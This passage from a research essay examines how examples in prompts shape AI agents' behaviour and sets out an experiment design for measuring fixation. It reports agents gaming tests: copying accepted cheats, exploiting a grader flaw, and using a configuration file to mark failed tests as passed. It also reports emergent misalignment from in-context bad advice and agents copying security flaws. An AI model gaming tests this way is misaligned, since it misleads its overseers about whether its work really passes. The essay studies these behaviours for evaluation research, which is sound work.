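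These two figures seem to come from teams that produced their own records. A problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat too, which would exaggerate the difference. Experiments with planted records avoid this bias. In these, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in the record to 96% with one. Two other models also cheated more when the record contained an accepted cheat: GPT-4.1 did so 86% of the time, compared with 9% without one, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% of the time, compared with 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

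Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours and no code was marked as accepted. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence than that from the planted records, because Vaid chose only the first cheater's position. The rate of cheating also depended on the problem, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second one.

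Most of these experiments began with a planted cheat, but cheating can also start and spread without one. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the library stored every accepted proof automatically, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

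### Copying a method or inferring permission

An accepted cheat shows an agent how to pass the test and suggests that passing this way is allowed. Several of Vaid's experiments changed either the method shown or the suggestion that it was allowed, one at a time.

| Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a lone agent a working cheat from an unnamed source | 7% | 20% |
| Saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, with no example in view | 6% | 44% |
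| Removing the labels from a record with an accepted cheat | 96% | 88% |
| Removing the sentence about acceptance from such a record | 96% | 81% |
| Adding a line to such a record to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |

The second row shows that apparent permission can lead to cheating even when there is nothing to copy. Agents also cheated when they had a method but no permission. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. Apparent permission and a method to copy therefore both seem to contribute to cheating.

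The first row may understate the effect of a method. In a later experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. If the experimenters also wrote the unnamed cheat, a more natural one might have had more effect. Agents can also learn from teammates' failures. When they saw six honest teammates whose code had failed, 14% cheated, while none cheated when they saw an empty record.

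In the experiment with the unnamed cheat, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would have found nothing. The agents reproduced the approach and gave up honest alternatives, which fits the narrow meaning of fixation. But the human designers who left the overflow device out of their measuring cups could have included one without any drawback, whereas Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, an accepted cheat is also evidence that the real task is to pass the tests.

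Other experiments support each explanation separately. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, under a rule that favoured environmentally certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Any model can pick a cheaper supplier without being shown how, yet a manager's approval, pressure from an employee and news of whether other agents had been fined each caused many violations. When the prompt mentioned a small fine and an unlikely audit, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, while Qwen 3.5 Flash's stayed at 100%. The models mentioned the rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so they hadn't overlooked it.

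Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence of copying in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They gave coding agents three, five or ten programs written for other tasks by models that had learned to trick the testing software. One trick used a configuration file to report failed tests as passed, and another ended the test program early. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used the first trick in 85% of its own programs and the second in 19%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file looks like ordinary reusable test code, whereas the early exit looks unrelated to the task. If so, agents may sometimes copy a trick because it looks like good practice.

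GPT-5.5 copied either trick less than 1% of the time. Hu and colleagues caution that a low rate can mean that a model didn't recognise a trick, couldn't carry it out, or was unwilling to. Vaid can rule out the first two explanations more easily for Claude Opus 5.5, because it identified the faulty test and reported it.

### Bad advice that affects unrelated answers

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as reckless advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any training. They attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context.

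Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether it matters how the examples are presented. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of either risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. In one version, the advice appeared as questions and answers, followed by the new question and a space for its answer. In the other, the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents. Another model judged the replies, and people who didn't know which version had produced them checked a sample.

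Across ten sets of examples for each topic, the question-and-answer version led to misaligned replies 31% of the time for finance and 32% for sports, compared with less than 1% for the document version. The difference was almost as large when the researchers counted only questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. In one case, someone asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home when given the question-and-answer examples, but learning some basic phrases when given the documents.

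In further experiments with 35 new questions, the researchers also tried putting the advice in earlier chat turns. The table shows the share of misaligned replies, given as a range where they tried four text formats.

| Presentation of the bad advice | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers in the text, with space for another answer | 53–58% | 55–68% |
| Excerpts from documents | 0% | 0–11% |
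| Earlier chat turns | 5% | 1% |
| Earlier chat turns, with a request to continue in the same way | 52% | 46% |

Bad examples had far less effect as ordinary chat turns than as inline text. One possible reason is that the inline version ends partway through a pattern and leaves the model to complete it, while the last chat message asks a standalone question. The question-and-answer layout can't fully explain the effect, because it had almost no effect when the researchers labelled the answers as bad examples or as reports about other people. A request to continue in the same way wasn't enough by itself either. When the examples contained sensible advice, none of the replies were misaligned.

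These results show that the same examples can seem harmless or harmful depending on whether the prompt presents them as information or as behaviour to continue. They don't show that lists cause worse behaviour than embedded examples, because Liu and colleagues didn't place the advice inside the materials of a problem.

More examples didn't make the effect stronger. The rate for financial advice was about 40% with two, four or eight examples but only 8% with 64. The researchers used only one set of examples for this comparison, so the content of the added examples or the length of the prompt could explain the fall. The effect also varied between models. With financial advice, the rate was about 11% for Grok 4.1, and the effect didn't appear in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. But those three models gave only 32 replies per condition, and a model with a true rate of 3% would give 32 acceptable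 replies in a row more than a third of the time.

Researchers have also found that many examples of a model complying with harmful requests can weaken its refusals.

### Examples given to the model that writes the test

Testers increasingly use one model to write the questions or scenarios for testing another. They may give the first model examples of what to write, often called seeds, without including them in the tested model's prompt. The seeds then can't teach the tested model to misbehave, but they can affect which situations the test includes.

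Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had a language model write questions to draw offensive replies from a chatbot, with and without example questions in the prompt. Without examples, the model continued a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. For the few-shot version, the researchers started the list with five of these questions, favouring ones that had already drawn offensive replies. The new questions drew offensive replies more often and were about as diverse as the first set, measured by how much their wording overlapped.

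This suggests that examples needn't narrow a test, though the researchers drew a new random set of five for every question from a very large pool, and a fixed set might have had a different effect. They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for questions that provoked offensive replies. The most aggressive version got such replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A high failure rate for the chatbot can therefore come from finding the same weakness repeatedly.

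Recent tests often start from a much smaller pool of examples. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that its generated prompts are tied to the human-written ones the model saw. *AutoRed* (2025) argues that methods based on seed examples can't uncover a broad enough range of failures, and proposes a method that doesn't use seeds. Its evidence includes a map of text embeddings, which may partly reflect differences in wording.

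The number of scenarios can also make a test look broader than it is. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether agents that operate a computer handle private information properly, has 117 scenarios based on 28 seeds. If every scenario from the same seed gave the same result, there would really be only 28 separate tests. For less extreme cases, survey researchers use the formula

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

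where N is the number of scenarios, m is the average number per seed and ρ is the correlation between results from the same seed. With N = 117, m ≈ 4.2 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the effective number is about 45.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that near-duplicate scenarios make coverage look broader than it is, and its method rejects new scenarios too similar to existing ones. This prevents repetition, but it doesn't ensure that the original seeds covered every important kind of failure. Adding seeds helps with that, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a new version of a tool that explores how models behave, came with 70 new scenarios. *TraceDance* (2026) instead looks for bad behaviour in records of real use. Its developers examined 20,000 sessions with two coding and assistant programs and identified recurring problems, such as a program claiming that tests had passed when it hadn't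 run them. This approach relies less on what researchers think of, but it can only find behaviour that has already occurred and left a visible trace.

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested directly how seed examples affect a measured rate of misbehaviour. Bloom is a tool from Anthropic that writes scenarios from a description of a behaviour, runs them and scores the results. The researchers gave the scenario writer between zero and four examples and tested whether four Claude models favoured their own work when they were supposed to judge neutrally. In the examples, the tested model was shown several items, told that it had produced one of them, and asked to choose the best.

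One example raised the measured rate of bias, and more examples of the same kind added little. Without examples, the scenario writer used a different format, which Gupta and colleagues consider equally valid but less effective at revealing the bias. The examples directed the test toward situations where the bias was more likely to appear, and possibly away from others. The tested models were the same throughout, so the lower rate without examples doesn't mean they were less biased.

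The models' ranking was more stable than the rates. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66 across the different numbers of examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently the least biased. The comparison covered only four models, so it is limited evidence that rankings hold when the examples change. Anthropic recommends always reporting Bloom's results with the seed, which is the full set of settings, including any examples.

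Examples aren't always necessary. In another experiment, Bloom tried to distinguish ordinary models from versions instructed to have an odd habit. It succeeded for nine of the ten habits, and examples made no noticeable difference. Examples may matter less when the description of a behaviour is precise, or when the behaviour is as obvious as a deliberately added habit.

### Behaviour that appears or disappears with examples

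When a model misbehaves only after seeing an example, an evaluator can conclude that the model is capable of the behaviour and that this kind of context can prompt it. The rate of misbehaviour measured with the example doesn't show how often the model would misbehave without one. That rate may still be a good estimate for a system whose agents read one another's work, since they could come across an accepted cheat in normal use. For this reason, Vaid recommends that tests of frontier models let agents see other agents' graded work.

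To find out what the example contributed, the evaluator needs versions of the prompt that change one thing at a time, such as one that marks the same cheat as rejected or one that replaces it with an honest solution. If the cheat has an effect only when marked as accepted, better labels might help. If it has nearly as much effect when marked as rejected, removing it from the shared record may be safer, although Vaid didn't test this.

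A behaviour that disappears when the prompt includes examples of good conduct may be suppressed rather than removed. Liu and colleagues suppressed misaligned replies with a system message. In four tests, Gemini gave misaligned replies between 40% and 56% of the time when prompts told it to continue the bad advice. When a system message told it to treat the advice as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 replies in each test were misaligned. A company that controls the prompt can use such a message, but the message doesn't change the underlying model.

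A few good replies are also weak evidence that the behaviour has gone. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging prompts by a single reply misclassified 7.6% of them, and recommends at least three replies per prompt. Detecting rare behaviour requires many more. If a model misbehaves in 1% of attempts, a test of 100 attempts will miss it 37% of the time, and a test of 300 will miss it 5% of the time. If good examples reduce the rate to 0.1%, even a test of 300 attempts will miss it 74% of the time, yet a system that handles 10,000 tasks a day would still misbehave in about ten of them.

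As in a capability test, the evaluator should try the model without examples and with dissimilar ones, and give the scenario writer different seeds. Even if the model then shows no unsafe behaviour, the evaluator can claim this only for the situations tested. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes the view that current tests aren't sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

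## A test that would compare the presentations directly

No published study appears to have given a language model the same examples, once in a list and once inside the problem, and measured how varied its solutions were each time. Two studies of coding agents come close. Both put the examples in a codebase, where an agent would normally find them.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small web service and asked four agents to add a function to it. Each run left one choice open, such as whether to return an ID as a number or as text. Without relevant examples in the codebase, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing files did the opposite, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 runs. The examples reversed the answers but didn't narrow them, because the answers hardly varied without them. Conflicting examples could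 add variety. When one of the six files returned text IDs and the others returned numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose text in 10 of 15 runs.

The researchers also tried leaving numeric IDs in all six files and putting a snippet with a text ID in the task description. Sonnet then never used text. GPT-6 Sol did the reverse, using text in 1 of 15 runs with the rewritten file and in all 15 with the snippet. This is the nearest thing to a published comparison of embedded and separate examples, but it is rough because the snippet competed with six opposing files, while the rewritten file competed with five, and the prompts in the file experiment told agents to follow existing conventions. The study also measured which of two options an agent adopted, which is evidence of copying but only weak evidence about diversity.

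Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that agents also copy security flaws. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. When the agents reviewed their own flawed code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so ignorance can't explain most of the copying. In a second experiment, with new web applications, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by only 3.4%. That experiment had two useful controls, one with no neighbouring applications and one with neighbours whose flaws couldn't occur in the new application. Those irrelevant flaws made little difference.

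### Eight versions of one prompt

A direct test needs eight versions of each prompt. One has no examples, and one has unrelated text of the same length. The other six use the list, chat-turn and embedded presentations, each once with two similar examples and once with two varied ones.

Suppose the task is to write a function for an online shop that finds the customers who have spent the most. The version without examples says "Complete the last function. Any correct method is acceptable." and gives this file:

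```
# Items
def price(item): return item["price"]

# Orders
def date(order): return order["date"]

# Customers
def total(customer): return customer["total"]

def biggest_spenders(customers, k):
    """Return the k customers with the highest totals."""
```

The list version puts two solved problems before the same file:

```
Example solutions:

def cheapest(items, k):
    return sorted(items, key=price)[:k]

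def newest(orders, k):
    return sorted(orders, key=date, reverse=True)[:k]
```

In the embedded version, these are existing functions in the shop's code:

```
# Items
def price(item): return item["price"]

def cheapest(items, k):
    return sorted(items, key=price)[:k]

# Orders
def date(order): return order["date"]

def newest(orders, k):
    return sorted(orders, key=date, reverse=True)[:k]

# Customers
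def total(customer): return customer["total"]

def biggest_spenders(customers, k):
    """Return the k customers with the highest totals."""
```

For chat-turn presentation, `cheapest` and `newest` are the answers in two earlier exchanges, and the last user message contains the file without examples.

These two examples are similar because both sort everything and keep the first k entries. To make them varied, the tester changes the last line of `newest` to `return heapq.nlargest(k, orders, key=date)`, which uses a heap to find the k largest entries without sorting the rest. The unrelated text could be two functions of the same length that calculate sales tax and format an address. It should come before the file in half the tasks and inside it in the other half, since examples appear in both places.

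The test includes unrelated text because almost any addition to a prompt can change which method a model chooses. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, added irrelevant details such as team names and colour themes to programming tasks. The share of answers using a particular method shifted by 26 percentage points on average. Some of that shift is chance, because it is the largest gap between any two details of the same kind, and each detail was run only five times. But in one task, a single method made up 35% of the answers without an added detail and between 68% and 84% with one. A tester who compared examples only with a bare prompt might blame the examples for narrowing that any extra text would have caused.

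All eight versions should use the same chat template. *In-Context Fixation* found that adding a template made Llama-3.2-3B copy the demonstrated labels less, though the effect varied between model families.

The sentence about acceptable methods also matters, because a model that matches existing code may be following a sensible convention. The sentence makes clear that there is no convention to follow, so if the model still copies, obedience is a less likely explanation.

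### The hidden-score grid as text

A function's place in a file shows its purpose, but not which methods nobody has tried. In Chan and colleagues' treasure hunt, the examples on the grid did show which areas were unexplored. A text version of that task would be closer to the human experiment, in which people did worst with the list.

A grid of 30 by 30 squares keeps the prompt to 900 entries. The model gets ten scored squares, none above 80, and then chooses 20 squares one at a time. Here is a corner of the grid with three examples, first as a list and then as a map:

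```
Scored squares (row, column): (2, 6) 68; (3, 7) 63; (6, 2) 74

    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2   .  .  .  .  . 68  .  .
3   .  .  .  .  .  . 63  .
4   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6   . 74  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used a similar procedure for a game in which players combine elements, such as water and fire, to discover new ones. At every turn, the model received the rules, the elements it had and the history of its attempts. In 500 turns, GPT-4o discovered 35 elements, people averaged 42 and the reasoning model o1 discovered 177. Current models may therefore find a small grid easy, so a tester should make the landscape rough enough to keep models' scores from bunching near the maximum, as people's did.

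Each choice the model makes also adds a scored square to the prompt. If these squares went into the list in one version and onto the map in another, the difference between the versions would grow with every turn. The program should therefore mark the model's own choices on a working map in every version and change only the placement of the ten original examples.

The grid test should include a version that the human experiment lacked, with the examples on a second map beside the working one. This would help distinguish the effect of having to convert coordinates from the effect of separating the examples from the problem.

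To measure fixation, the tester would calculate how far each of the model's choices is from the nearest example square, and compare this with the same distance for choices the model makes without seeing the examples. The tester would also record how much of the grid lies within three squares of at least one choice.

### What to measure in the coding task

The tester measures copying by counting the examples' features in the answers and comparing the count with the one from the unrelated-text version. In the shop task, the features of the similar examples include the call to `sorted`, the slice that keeps k entries and the one-line body.

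The tester measures diversity by counting solution types. The shop task has at least five: sorting everything, using a heap, repeatedly removing the largest entry, keeping a running list of the best k, and partitioning the customers around a chosen total. Narula and colleagues identified such types with a program that analyses the structure of code. Its results matched a manual check on 87% of 100 samples.

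A classifier should pass a simple check before anyone relies on it. For mathematics problems, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) has a model write three solutions that use different methods, and three that present one method in different ways. A good classifier would find three types in the first set and one in the second. Programming tasks could use the same check.

The count should include only correct answers, and it should compare equal numbers of them. Otherwise, an example that made the model more accurate could appear to make it more varied, because a larger set has more chances to include a rare type. If a task has N correct answers and n_i of them are of type i, the expected number of types in a random group of m is

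Σ_i [1 − C(N − n_i, m) / C(N, m)]

This uses the same counting as the pass@k formula. If 20 correct answers consist of 14 sorts, 5 heaps and 1 partition, a random ten of them would contain about 2.5 types on average. Tasks with very few correct answers in either version can't contribute to this comparison, so the tester should report how many such tasks there were.

The shop task is simple enough to illustrate the prompts but too easy for measuring success. If nearly every answer is correct, pass@1 and pass@10 will be close to 1 even if the examples change which methods the model uses. In one of Narula and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 switched completely from one method of finding prime numbers to another when the prompt changed, and every answer passed with either prompt. The main test therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time, preferably with time limits that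 rule out different methods on different tasks. The tester can find these tasks in a trial run but should then generate new answers for the main test, because some tasks will have had middling scores in the trial only by chance.

The test could start with the problems in *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026). The paper's 1,000 test problems include 428 for which people wrote two correct programs with different overall approaches. Someone would still have to write a small codebase around each problem for the embedded version. Models' answers to these problems vary somewhat, so an example could narrow them. In samples of 50 answers, the most varied of 24 models had an effective number of 4.8 solutions, compared with 14.3 for the programs people had written.

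### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Copied features | Solution types | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any extra text narrows the answers | No more than with unrelated text | As few with unrelated text as with examples | No consistent difference between examples and unrelated text |
| The model infers which method the user wants | More with similar examples, in every presentation | Fewer with similar examples, but not with varied ones | pass@10 falls where tasks need another method |
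| Lists cause fixation | Most with a list | Fewest with a list | pass@10 lowest with a list |
| Existing code acts as a precedent | Most with embedded examples | Fewest with embedded examples | pass@10 lowest with embedded examples |
| The model continues what looks like its own work | Most with chat turns | Fewest with chat turns | pass@10 lowest with chat turns |
| Lists are hard to convert into maps | No difference between presentations of code | A list is worse only on the grid | A list lowers scores only on the grid |
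| Examples only clarify the output format | Only the format is copied | No change | pass@1 and pass@10 both rise |

Several explanations could be partly right. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the fourth explanation might hold for Sonnet but not for GPT-6 Sol, so the test should cover at least two models. The most important result for capability evaluations would be a rise in pass@1 with a fall in pass@10.

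### How many tasks the test needs

Each task appears in all eight versions, so the tester can compare two versions task by task. The number of tasks needed is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / d)²

Here d is the smallest average difference worth detecting, and SD is the standard deviation of the difference across tasks. 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For a difference of 0.6 solution types and an SD of 2.0, n is 87.1, so the test needs 88 tasks. With 8 versions of each task and 20 answers to each version, each model must give 88 × 8 × 20 = 14,080 responses.

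The standard deviation is a guess until someone runs a trial. The test would need only 50 tasks if the standard deviation were 1.5, but 137 if it were 2.5. Drawing more answers per task would help only a little if most of the variation came from the tasks.

The calculation covers one comparison, but eight versions form 28 pairs. At the 5% level, one or two pairs would probably look significant even if all the versions had the same effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons.

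| Comparisons | Tasks | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 14,080 |
| 4 | 124 | 19,840 |
| All 28 | 175 | 28,000 |

Four comparisons chosen in advance would answer the main questions. Two compare examples in a list with examples embedded in the problem, once using similar examples and once using varied ones. The other two compare unrelated text with similar examples in a list and with similar examples embedded in the problem. Testing whether similarity matters more in a list than in the problem takes more data because it compares two differences. If those differences vary independently, detecting a gap of 0.6 types between them takes 175 tasks, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

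The grid test would also be fairly large. Detecting the human difference of 2.3 points would take 146 landscapes if a model's scores varied as much as people's (a standard deviation of about 7 points) and its results with the two layouts were independent.

### Which settings to average

The test produces results for different presentations, wordings and models, and averaging the wrong ones could hide the effect. *Measured or Real?*, by Yifeng Li and Ziang Ni, gives a useful rule for choosing which to average. If a setting is part of a result's name, as in "accuracy with two examples", it is a protocol, and the researcher reports a separate result for each protocol. If the setting isn't part of the name and its values are interchangeable, those values are replicates, and the researcher averages over them. The researcher classifies the settings before seeing the data.

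In this test, the presentation, the similarity of the examples and the model are protocols. "List" and "chat turns" must stay separate, since the same two examples can lower a model's accuracy in one format and raise it in the other. Different wordings of "Complete the last function" and different orders of the two examples are replicates. Each task should use the same wording and order in all eight versions, but the wording and order should vary between tasks. If the 20 answers to one version came from several wordings, the differences in wording could add solution types.

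When it is unclear whether a setting should count as a protocol, Li and Ni advise treating it as one, because averaging results that should be kept separate is a much worse mistake than separating results that could be averaged. They simulated comparisons between pairs of models under two protocols. When the same model was better under both, analysing the protocols separately gave the right verdict for 89.5% of pairs, while averaging them found a winner for almost all. When the better model depended on the protocol, averaging declared a false overall winner for 64.6% of pairs, and separate analysis never did.

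### What to record, and what to run first

Even an evaluator who never runs this test can make results easier to interpret by recording:

- the full text and order of the examples, who or what wrote them, and how the evaluator chose them
- whether they appeared in a list, in chat turns or inside the problem, and which chat template surrounded them
- which methods they use, and how closely they resemble the test problems
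- whether the people whose misuse the test is about could have obtained similar examples
- the results without examples, under otherwise identical settings
- the number of attempts per task, with pass@1, pass@k and the number of solution types among the correct answers

For agents, the record should also include every file the agent opened, because the agent chooses some of its own examples. Zhu and colleagues checked 45 of the runs in which Sonnet followed the nearest files. The conflicting files had been in its context every time, so it hadn't simply missed them.

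The smallest useful pilot would use three of the eight versions: unrelated text, similar examples in a list, and the same examples embedded in the code. Similar examples are the better choice because they should narrow the answers most, if examples narrow them at all. With 20 tasks and 20 answers per task in each version, the pilot would take 1,200 responses. It could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 1.25 solution types, but it would provide a first estimate of the standard deviation and show whether the classifier works and whether the answers vary enough to be narrowed. If so, extending the three versions to 88 tasks would bring the total to 5,280 responses, enough for one planned comparison between the list and the embedded examples.
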